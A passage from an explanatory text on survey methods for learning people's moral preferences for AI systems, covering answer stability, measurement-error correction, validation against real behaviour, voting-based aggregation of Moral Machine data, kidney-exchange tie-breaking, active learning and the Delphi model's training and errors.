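An AMCE always compares a level with a reference level, and this can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose nurses and relatives choose between systems that tell the nurse, the daughter or a doctor, with these invented results:

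| Person told | Chosen by nurses | Chosen by relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 40% | 60% |
| Daughter | 50% | 50% |
| Doctor | 60% | 40% |

Nurses and relatives both choose telling the daughter half the time, but they disagree about telling the nurse and telling the doctor. If telling the nurse is the reference level, the AMCE of telling the daughter is +10 points among nurses and −10 among relatives, which makes the two groups appear to disagree about the daughter.

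The percentages in the table are marginal means. A marginal mean is the probability that people choose an option with a given level of a feature, averaged over the other features: MM = E[Y | X = level]. It doesn't depend on a reference level, so it is safer for comparing groups, but it doesn't show what a majority prefers either.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* estimated marginal means and AMCEs separately for people with different attitudes. On seven-point scales, it classified scores of 1 to 3 as low and 5 to 7 as high, and left out everyone who scored 4. Leaving out the middle makes the groups distinct, but it can make the public look more divided than it is.

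Researchers can't randomly assign people's age or gender, so a difference between groups may have another cause. Women who used the Moral Machine favored female characters more than men did, but the women were also more likely to be young. Awad and colleagues therefore put gender, age, income, education, politics and religion into the same regression. The answers about politics and religion need extra caution because users gave them after judging the accidents, which might have influenced what they said.

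Searching many groups for differences produces false findings, just as testing many interactions does. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) gives every pairing of a feature level with a group its own coefficient. With 20 feature levels and 15 groups, that makes 300 coefficients, and about 15 of them would be significant at the usual 5 percent level even if none of the groups differed. A stricter threshold, such as the 1 percent that Awad and colleagues used, reduces the number of false findings, and preregistration also helps.

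### Weighting an unrepresentative sample

If some groups are overrepresented in the sample, the researcher can give each of their members less weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Suppose 240 of the 300 care-home respondents are under 60, and 70 percent of them support telling someone, compared with 40 percent of the 60 older respondents. Overall support is then 64 percent. If people under 60 make up only 60 percent of the adult population, each younger respondent gets a weight of 0.75 and each older one a weight of 2, which lowers overall support to 58 percent.

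Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on 60 older people. The weighted sample is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 240. Weighting also assumes that the older people who answered think like those who didn't. If the survey reached only older people who are comfortable with computers, doubling their weight could make the estimate worse.

The problem grows when researchers weight by several characteristics at once. Awad and colleagues needed 300 groups to match their American respondents to the census on four characteristics. Twenty of these groups, which made up less than 4 percent of the census data, had no Moral Machine respondents to weight, so the team had to leave them out.

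Anyone analyzing a worldwide survey must also decide which population the weights should match. Awad and colleagues describe three options and consider each both justifiable and open to criticism. Counting every visitor equally favors the countries where the website was popular. Giving every country the same weight makes Luxembourg count as much as India, and weighting by population gives the largest countries most of the influence. Similarly, the company that runs the care home could weight the answers to match all adults or only the residents and families who will live with the system.

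## Checking whether answers are stable and match conduct

Researchers who average the ratings in the care-home survey treat each one as the respondent's view. If the same people would answer differently on another day, the ratings partly reflect chance. Researchers can check this by showing people the same cases again. They can also compare people's answers with what they do in similar real situations.

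### The kidney retests

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. To make these pairs harder to recognize, the researchers randomly switched the patients between left and right and listed their features in a different order.

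In the second study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterward and their weight. The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be hard.

| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
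| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Hard 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Hard 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Stability in this table is the share of showings in which a person chose the patient they chose more often. It cannot fall below 50 percent, and it is higher than the chance that two answers match. Someone who gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time will contradict themselves across two showings 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24 percent of the time. The average contradiction rate for the hard pairs was lower, at about 20 percent by a rough calculation from the published figures, because some people never wavered and others wavered a lot.

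These results come from 52 of the 82 people recruited, because the rest answered fewer than half the questions. People who finish such a long study are probably more careful than most, so the general public's answers may be less stable. Even in this group, only five people answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. A window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 percent of cases. In the hard pairs, people also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, with a median of 8 seconds against 6. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, because the patients in the first easy pair differed in all five features, as they did in the hard pairs.

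The closeness of the decision mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and used it to score both patients in each pair. In the hard pairs, people's answers were less stable when their model gave the two patients similar scores (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). This makes it harder to model a person's values. Close decisions are the most informative because they show where a preference switches from one patient to the other, but a single answer is least reliable in those cases.

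A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar results. It repeated six pairs of patients twice in each session, with sessions about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient.

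### Whether people's priorities drift

A person's answers to single cases can vary even if they always weigh the features the same way. To see whether the weights changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for random pairs of patients. Agreement between models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

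Boerstler and colleagues had made a similar comparison, and their result looks alarming because people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73 to 75 percent.

But 60 choices are too few to estimate anyone's priorities precisely. When the researchers simulated respondents who followed one fixed rule perfectly, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 88 to 89 percent of pairs. More than half of the apparent drift may therefore come from the method. The comparison with strangers is also uneven, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, and so much more data. Some of the drift is probably real, but less than the raw figures suggest.

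Instability also makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared 153 people whose answers and models were both in the less stable half of the sample with 147 whose answers and models were both in the more stable half. A neural network trained on each person's own choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the less stable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers.

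Part of that gap is unavoidable. If someone gives an answer they don't mean 10 percent of the time, a perfect model of their views will still get 10 percent of their answers wrong. The extra errors are therefore weak evidence that the models learned the wrong values. But in three of four tests, errors for the unstable group rose with time since training, which is more worrying. Constant noise would have added the same number of errors throughout, so either these people's priorities were changing or their answers were becoming more careless.

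### Noise or a change of mind

There is nothing wrong with changing one's answer for a reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tried to find out how often people who change their answers have one. They showed 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. Respondents rated whether the agent should do it, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not). About a week later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with new names for the characters.

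On average, 14 percent of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The figure ranged from 8 to 20 percent across the dilemmas, and 54 percent of people changed sides on at least one. The average reversal was 3.6 points, larger than a move from 3 to 5. A psychologist who used one dilemma to sort people into utilitarians and others would classify about one person in seven differently a week later.

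A third session, with 241 of the same people, helped to distinguish considered changes of mind from wavering. People who had changed sides on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of changing sides again, whereas someone who has thought a case through and changed their mind should keep the new view. Only 16 percent reported changing their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Most reversals therefore look like wavering, though considered changes may be somewhat more common than reported because people do not always notice or remember why their views changed.

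People can have views and still change their answers when asked the same question again. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people identical two-option questions twice, mostly about policies and political candidates. Across 53 surveys, 23 percent gave different answers, often only moments apart. The estimate from a 1948 election survey is about 22 percent, so decades of better questionnaires seem to have made little difference. Rewriting four old questions to meet current standards also had no significant effect on stability. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in human decisions that remains even when people know what they want. If they are right, clearer vignettes can't remove this randomness, but researchers can reduce its effect by asking more than once.

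### Which answer a system should follow

Keswani and colleagues ask which preference an AI system should follow when a person's preferences change. Over the sessions, people with stable answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, which would make the early answers better, or working out what they cared about, which would make the later ones better. The choices look the same in both cases, so no simple rule will do.

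Some training methods follow the latest answer by giving recent choices more weight. Always doing so assumes that people are learning, while averaging all the answers assumes that they are not. Neither assumption is safe without asking people why they changed their answers.

The care-home researcher could do this at the end of a second session. If a respondent on Monday accepted the system telling the nurse but on Thursday rejected it, the researcher would show them both answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. If the respondent says "I hadn't noticed that she understands the risk," Thursday's answer should count, because that reason bears on the case. If the respondent says "I was rushing on Thursday," that is a reason to keep Monday's answer. This conversation has to come after the last repeated vignette so that it can't affect the ratings.

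Some respondents will say they could go either way. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may choose differently on different days while following a stable policy. The researcher should record this as indifference. This indifference gives a developer no reason to prefer either option, but it does not justify an arbitrary choice, because the patients or residents affected will care which option is chosen.

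Unstable answers matter more when a system is meant to represent one person's judgment than when it represents the public's. Random reversals partly cancel out in a survey of thousands, so a rule based on public opinion can tolerate a good deal of wavering. An assistant that models one doctor's priorities can't average over many respondents. If that doctor answered each hard case only once, on a bad afternoon, the assistant will treat those answers as the doctor's considered view.

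### Correcting an estimate for reversed answers

When answers are yes or no, random mistakes shrink the effects that a survey measures, and the size of the shrinkage can be worked out. Assume that every respondent has a definite view but gives the opposite answer 10 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. Two showings of the same case disagree when exactly one of the two answers is a mistake:

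2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, or 18 percent

Two mistakes in a row look like consistency, which is why the figure isn't 20 percent.

Now let true support for telling the nurse be 70 percent without a request for secrecy and 45 percent with one. The survey will record 90 percent of the supporters correctly and add 10 percent of the opponents:

| Vignette | True support | Calculation | Recorded support |
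|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 70% | 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 | 66% |
| Request | 45% | 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 55 | 46% |
| Effect of the request | −25 points | | −20 points |

The recorded effect is 80 percent of the true one. In general, if τ is the probability of a mistake and d is the share of repeated pairs that disagree:

recorded effect = true effect × (1 − 2τ)

τ = [1 − √(1 − 2d)] ÷ 2

The researcher observes d, calculates τ and divides the recorded effect by 1 − 2τ. If d is 0.18, τ is 0.10, and dividing the recorded effect of −20 points by 0.8 gives the true effect of −25 points.

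Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, developed this correction after rerunning eight published conjoint experiments in political science. They repeated each respondent's first question at the end of a short series, with the two profiles switched. On average, people chose the same profile 77 percent of the time. By the formulas above, about 13 percent of answers were mistakes and the measured effects were 73 percent of their true size. None of the 9,472 respondents across all their surveys reported noticing the repetition, so adding one question is an easy way to measure the problem.

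The correction always makes a single effect larger, but it can shrink or reverse a difference between groups. If younger people make more mistakes than older people, a feature will seem to matter less to younger people even when both groups care about it equally. Clayton and colleagues calculated 1,870 differences between groups in the effect of a feature. Correcting each group for its own error rate enlarged 82 percent of the differences, reduced 12 percent and reversed 5 percent. In one experiment, men and women appeared to differ by 4 points in how they judged immigrants who had previously entered the country without permission. After the correction, the difference was half a point and no longer significant.

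Mistakes of this kind pull a percentage toward 50 but not past it, so on average they can't turn a minority into a majority. In the second hard kidney pair, where the more popular patient got 52.9 percent of the answers, sampling error is the bigger problem. With only 52 people, that figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

The care-home researcher needs the correction only when counting ratings of 5 or more as support. If the researcher analyzes the ratings directly, random errors that average zero make the estimates less precise but don't shrink them.

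### When the correction goes wrong

The formula uses one error rate for every case. Clayton and colleagues defend this with experiments in which reliability hardly varied with the content of the profiles, except in extreme and artificial comparisons. In the kidney studies, however, answers to hard pairs were much less stable than answers to easy ones. The results probably differ because random profiles in political science seldom produce a choice on which 99 percent of people agree, whereas moral surveys often include such cases on purpose.

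Correcting for mistakes with a single error rate can make an estimate worse when some cases are harder than others. Suppose true support for telling the nurse is 95 percent without a request and 60 percent with one, a true effect of 35 points. The case without a request is easy, so only 1 percent of answers are mistakes, compared with 20 percent when there is a request. The survey then records support of 94 and 56 percent, an effect of 38 points, which is already slightly too large. Repeated answers disagree 17 percent of the time on average across the two cases, and correcting with that average raises the effect to 47 points. Researchers should repeat both easy and hard cases and estimate a separate error rate for each.

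The formula also assumes that the two answers are independent. If respondents remember their first answer and repeat it, the survey will look more reliable than it is and the correction will be too small. If some people change their minds between the two showings, the formula treats the changes as errors and corrects too much. Respondents are more likely to remember their first answer when the repeat comes in the same session, but waiting a week gives them more time to reconsider. Errors that mostly go in one direction, such as when people hide an embarrassing opinion, need a different formula.

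Finally, some respondents may have no view on the question. If a request lowers support by 25 points among four-fifths of respondents and the rest answer at random, the survey records an effect of 20 points, which is the correct average for the whole group. But the random answers make 10 percent of repeated pairs disagree, so the formula raises the effect to 22 points, which is too high for the whole group and too low for the people who have a view.

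Even a sound correction fixes only averages. It can't identify which answers were mistakes, so a model trained on the individual answers still learns from the wrong ones. If each answer has an independent 10 percent chance of being a mistake, asking three times and keeping the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8 percent. A developer with a limited budget should repeat questions about hard cases first, since they need it most.

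### Comparing answers with real decisions

Stable answers can still be poor guides to what people do. To test this, researchers need a real decision that closely resembles the vignette, such as the secret ballots some Swiss municipalities held until 2003 on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received leaflets describing each applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, showed survey respondents imaginary applicants described by the same kinds of features, such as country of origin, education and language skills. They then compared each feature's effect in the surveys with its effect in the votes.

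Of the survey designs that Hainmueller and colleagues tested, conjoint tables in which respondents evaluated two immigrants side by side matched the real votes most closely. The effects in this design were, on average, within 2 percentage points of those in the votes.

This is strong evidence that vignettes can reveal which features drive a real decision. But the real decision was much like a survey question, since voters read a short description of a stranger and marked a ballot in private. A driver about to hit a pedestrian decides under very different conditions. Because secret votes can't be linked to survey answers, the comparison was also between groups, and it can't show that any particular person voted as they would have answered.

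Petzold and Wolbring (2019), in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, compared students' survey answers with what other students did when they did not know they were being studied. In this German field experiment, they randomly assigned students either to receive an email that seemed to have reached them by mistake, or to see a picture of the same email in a survey and say how they would react. The email told its intended recipient about a scholarship, and the researchers varied the scholarship's value and whether the recipient had a German or an Arabic name. The share of students who said they would respond differed from the share who did, but the name and the scholarship's value had similar relative effects in both experiments.

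A survey may correctly show that people treat one group worse than another but give the wrong figure for how many people will help either group. The comparison is enough for a developer who wants to know which features matter, but one who needs to predict how many nurses will act on an alert should run a trial.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a trolley dilemma in the laboratory. Each participant saw one cage with five mice and another with one. The experimenters said the five would soon get a painful electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but participants didn't know that. Of those who faced this choice, 84 percent pressed the button, while 66 percent of those who only read about it said they would. Participants' answers to standard written dilemmas, most of them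 about killing people, did not predict who pressed.

The last result is less damaging than it sounds. A person can reasonably refuse to kill one person to save five and still redirect a shock among mice. The retests also suggest that answers to such dilemmas are fairly unreliable, and an unreliable measure predicts poorly. The gap between 66 and 84 percent is harder to explain away, because both groups considered the same choice. In this case, at least, people imagining a dilemma were less willing to act than people facing it.

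### When a mismatch counts against the survey

Whether such a gap discredits a survey depends on what respondents were asked. Answers to "What would you do?" are predictions, so they are wrong if respondents act differently.

People who answer "What should be done?" about a vignette aren't predicting their own behavior. A student might say that people ought to pass on a stranger's scholarship email, then delete one because it is late and she is busy. She has fallen short of her own standard, but that doesn't refute it, and an email assistant built to follow her conduct would copy her laziness. Similarly, the people who praised cars that would sacrifice their passengers preferred to buy cars that would not. That preference matters to a manufacturer, but it doesn't prove that their moral judgment was insincere or mistaken.

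A close match between survey answers and conduct does not make the judgments right. The Swiss survey reproduced the votes, including the disadvantage that voters imposed on applicants from some countries. In 2003, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled that deciding citizenship applications by such ballots was unconstitutional. A system trained on the survey answers would have predicted the votes well and discriminated against the same applicants.

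Even so, conduct can sometimes reveal a fault in a judgment about what should be done. People who face the real choice may notice something that the vignette didn't make clear to them, such as that doing nothing also leaves five animals to suffer. Or they may have doubted the facts when they read the vignette and believed them only in the laboratory. In both cases, they understood the situation less well when they gave their written answer.

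When people act against their survey answers, researchers can ask them afterward what they think they should have done. This helps distinguish weakness of will from a judgment that the survey answer was wrong. In the care home, the researcher could ask nurses how the home should respond when a resident who understands the risk secretly stops taking her tablets, then use the home's records to see what the same nurses did in such cases. If a nurse said that the daughter should not be told but told her anyway, the researcher would ask about that decision. If the nurse says, "I shouldn't have, but she kept phoning," the researcher can keep the survey answer. If the nurse says, "I realized that the daughter was the only person she would listen to," the researcher has reason to change the answer and to add the daughter's relationship with her mother to the next version of the vignette.

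## Turning survey answers into decision rules and training data

The care-home system will deal with residents whom no vignette described, so its engineers need a way to use the survey's answers to decide new cases. They can fit a mathematical model to people's choices and have the system pick the option with the highest score. Or they can train a language model on written situations and people's verdicts about them, then have it judge new descriptions.

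### An election among models of voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used data from the Moral Machine to build mathematical models of 1.3 million people's preferences. They proposed that a self-driving car settle a dilemma by holding an instant vote among these models. The car would do this only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter.

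They started with 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors, about 14 each. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 types of character, and how many there are in total. They then estimated 23 weights for each visitor, using this model:

P(x chosen over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)

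As in the Bradley-Terry model, an outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features. The function Φ uses the bell curve to convert a difference in scores into a probability, so a difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 84 percent and 2 gives 98 percent.

A car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weights in advance. The car scores its options with the average weights and takes the highest-scoring one. The researchers proved that if the averaged model describes the voters, this option would win or tie for first under any of the common voting rules. Engineers therefore don't have to decide which voting rule is fairest.

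But the proof applies to the voters that the averaged model describes, and averaging can change who wins. Suppose three people vote on whether the care-home system should tell the nurse or the daughter:

| Voter | Nurse's score minus daughter's score | Chance of choosing the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 16% |
| Ben | −1 | 16% |
| Chloe | +3 | 99.9% |
| Average | +0.33 | 44% |

The average difference in scores is positive, so the averaged model's choice is to tell the nurse. In an election among the three separate models, the nurse would get 44 percent of the vote and the daughter would win. Chloe outweighs the other two in the average because her more consistent choices give her larger weights.

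Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often this happens by comparing the averaged model's choices with simulated elections among the visitors' separate models. In 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten, so averaging did little harm here. The test compares models only with other models, so the 98.2 percent does not measure how accurately the system predicts what people want.

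The model fitted to each visitor's choices may not represent that visitor's preferences accurately. In a simulation with ten features, models fitted to 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3 percent of the time, and models fitted to 100 choices did so 92.4 percent of the time. Moral Machine visitors made only about 14 choices each, which means that many different sets of 23 weights would usually fit one person's choices equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many people.

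The distortion from forced choice does not cancel out. The system has separate weights for men and women and will use them. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should determine who lives. They also note that the data don't include probabilities or degrees of harm, which a real car would have to account for.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Awad had described the purpose of the Moral Machine experiment as purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues, who include Awad, openly acknowledge that the website was meant to show how people decide, and that they later realized its data could also automate decisions. The respondents were self-selected and had no equal-treatment option, which is a much bigger problem for automating decisions than for describing how people make them.

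The method is more likely to work when a few well-informed people answer many questions. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that delivers donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared organizations that could receive a donation, and many made up to 100 comparisons. Models of individual participants predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy.

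### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave survey answers a smaller role. Some kidney patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs swap donors, or three or more trade in a cycle. An algorithm looks for the set of exchanges that produces the most transplants, and several sets can tie.

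Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name four features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to, to find out which ones people would accept for breaking ties. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, although the question had given it as an example. Health-related habits such as drinking came next, followed by general health. Another 289 people then compared all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients, and the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn these 8,092 choices into weights.

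| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Weight from the survey | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | No | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Yes | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 5 a day | No | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 1 a month | No | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Yes | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Yes | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | 5 a day | No | 0.011 | 0.994 |
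| 70 | 5 a day | Yes | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The first patient's weight is more than four times the second's. The weights reflect how often people chose one patient over another, not how much more they valued that patient's life. As Noothigattu and colleagues point out, if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life has nine times the value.

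Freedman and colleagues limited the damage this could do by having their algorithm first find the largest possible number of transplants, then use the weights only to choose among solutions that reach it. The weights therefore never determine whether one young patient should come before two old ones, a question the survey didn't include. They also tried the evenly spaced weights in the table, which keep the patients in the same order but make the gaps between weights tiny. The algorithm matched almost the same proportions of each type of patient, so the results depended mainly on the order.

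In 20 simulations of five years of exchanges, the algorithm matched about 61.7 percent of pairs with or without the survey's weights. Each type of patient had about the same chance of a match without the weights, but with them the algorithm matched the most favored type nearly twice as often as the least favored.

Almost all of this change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The survey didn't mention blood type, but its results mostly determined which of these already disadvantaged patients would get a kidney. The survey also required people to choose a patient, whereas McElfresh and colleagues found that many people prefer to flip a coin between similar patients. An algorithm that breaks ties at random fits that preference better than one that uses the weights.

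Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say that would require considering more than two ages, getting medical advice about matters such as the outlook after skin cancer, and involving patients, donors and hospital staff.

### What people say about their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. They asked which features of a patient matter, then had each person choose one patient from each of three pairs and explain the choices. Everyone got the same second and third pairs, which came from Boerstler and colleagues' retests, in which many people had changed their answers.

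Half of those interviewed used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. Several cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One explained that losing a parent is an enormous loss whether one child suffers it or two. Suppose such a person gives a patient 4 points for having any dependents and nothing extra for a second. The straight line that best fits patients with zero, one and two dependents adds 2 points for each. It undervalues the first dependent and favors a patient with two dependents over a patient with one, which this person would reject.

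Some people gave a feature more or less weight depending on the other features. Two said that child dependents matter only when the children are young, or when the patient is young enough that they probably are. Others ignored small differences, such as a two-year difference in time on the waiting list, and then decided by whichever important feature remained. Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while discussing it, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions.

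People also gave different reasons for the same preference. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for their past behavior. A choice model could give drinking the same negative weight for both groups. But if a patient had stopped drinking years ago, the first group would have little reason to count her past drinking against her, while the second might still do so.

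When asked to compare five descriptions of decision-making with their own, many interviewees said that assigning weights to features and adding them up came closest, though they could not give exact weights, so weighted sums may still be useful. People's explanations may differ from how they decided, and 20 interviews are too few to show how common any method is among the public. Researchers can best use the interviews to choose which thresholds and interactions to test in a larger survey.

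Keswani and colleagues argue that if-then rules and neural networks also have problems. If-then rules can represent thresholds, but covering every case might take too many rules to be practical. A neural network can fit complicated patterns, but people would find it hard to check whether it reaches its decisions for reasons they accept. Thirteen interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with considerable human oversight.

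### Choosing the next question

Random questions waste much of a respondent's time. If someone has chosen a patient who would gain ten years of life over one who would gain two, they will almost certainly choose eleven years over two. Active learning avoids such questions by using the person's earlier answers to select each new question, usually one whose answer the current model cannot predict. In theory, it can learn a person's preferences from far fewer answers, which would help with surveys as short as the Moral Machine's.

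Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues argue in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that this advantage depends on people having stable preferences, answering without much noise and deciding roughly as the model assumes. They tested this by comparing two active methods with random questions on simulated respondents whose true preferences they knew. One method picks the question closest to the point where the model's prediction would flip. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps many possible models of the person and picks the question whose answer should best distinguish between them.

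Both active methods predicted the simulated people's choices better than random questions did, as long as those people kept the same preferences and followed a weighted sum. Keswani and colleagues then changed these preferences partway through. In one test with five features, people began to decide by their most important feature alone after ten questions, and the Bayesian method regained its lead over random questions within another ten. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, the active methods, which had chosen questions to suit the old preferences, did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse.

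Active learning also helped less when the researchers fitted the wrong kind of model. It had little or no advantage when the simulated people followed if-then rules but the researchers fitted a weighted sum. It still helped when people's preferences included only a few interactions.

Active learning also tends to select close decisions, where people's answers are least stable. In the simulations, the Bayesian method still did better than random questions when answers to close decisions were noisy, but it lost most of its advantage when the weights varied substantially from one question to the next.

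These results come from simulations, so they show when active learning would fail but not how often real people meet those conditions. Respondents also no longer see cases in random order. If one disturbing case affects the next answer, the method will treat the change as a preference and choose later questions accordingly. The care-home researcher could mix in some random questions, leave them out when fitting the model, and use them to check its predictions. If a model trained with active learning doesn't predict those answers better than one trained on the same number of random questions, there is no reason to use active learning.

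### Delphi and its training data

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that gave moral verdicts on any situation a visitor typed in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* as an experiment in predicting people's judgments of everyday situations. The public demonstration received more than four million queries.

Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments from several earlier datasets. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that these judgments come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

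The figure of 1.7 million overstates the number of separate human judgments, because several training examples can depend on one person's verdict. Software reversed statements such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and added the reversed versions with the opposite answer. It also combined actions with different amounts of context and varied the grammar and punctuation.

The features in these descriptions did not vary independently, unlike those in the vignettes of a factorial survey. If people on Reddit mention money mostly when someone has cheated a friend, a model may learn to treat the mention of money as a sign of wrongdoing, and adding more posts of the same kind would not correct this.

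The researchers began with UNICORN, a version of Google's T5 language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They chose it because it had already been trained on common-sense questions, and moral verdicts often depend on how the world works. For instance, to judge whether someone may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, a model needs to have learned that this is dangerous. They then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. For each situation, the resulting model, Delphi, produced a category (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

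On 1,000 test cases, at least two of three crowdworkers found Delphi's answer plausible 92.8 percent of the time. This test is generous on questions that divide people, because a person may find an answer plausible without agreeing with it. GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent without examples and 82.8 percent with 30 examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without examples. These scores are old, so we can infer little from them about current models.

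Delphi also responded sensibly to many changes in context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. In a set of 259 situations of varying complexity, added context always moved its verdicts in the same direction as people's. Agreement was 74.5 percent when the researchers also compared the size of the change.

### Delphi's mistakes

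Visitors quickly found worse answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for your children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. People also got it to produce racist and sexist statements and to endorse genocide. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterward visitors had to accept conditions before asking anything. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* adds that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

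The 2025 paper tested Delphi for bias more systematically. The researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted an error whenever Delphi disagreed with a statement. Delphi was wrong about 1.3 percent of the statements overall and about 6 percent of those on groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2 percent.

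Jiang and colleagues suggest that Delphi had learned both the world's inequalities and people's hopes for something better. Ambiguity may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be a moral claim or a claim about what the law guarantees in practice, and someone could reject the second while believing the first. Either way, a system that screened statements about rights would have given different results depending on one word.

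Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was also patchy. It correctly treated a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam. But it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where people consider it unclean.

The researchers tried two ways to correct Delphi's errors. For Delphi+, they selected 78,131 queries from the public demonstration, many about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three people check each answer. Training on the corrections reduced the error rate on the rights statements from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. The second method combined Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A program checked for contradictions among the rules and Delphi's verdicts on the event, its parts and paraphrases of it, then chose the verdict that best resolved them. This improved accuracy by 3.7 percent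 on difficult queries from the public but reduced it by 2.0 percent on the Norm Bank.

### Whether Delphi described people or instructed them

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, reject the whole project of training models to make moral judgments, and they think greater accuracy would not make it acceptable. They argue that any system that gives moral verdicts prescribes what users should think, whatever its makers intend. Delphi's makers said that it described people's moral views, but its answers took the form "it's wrong".

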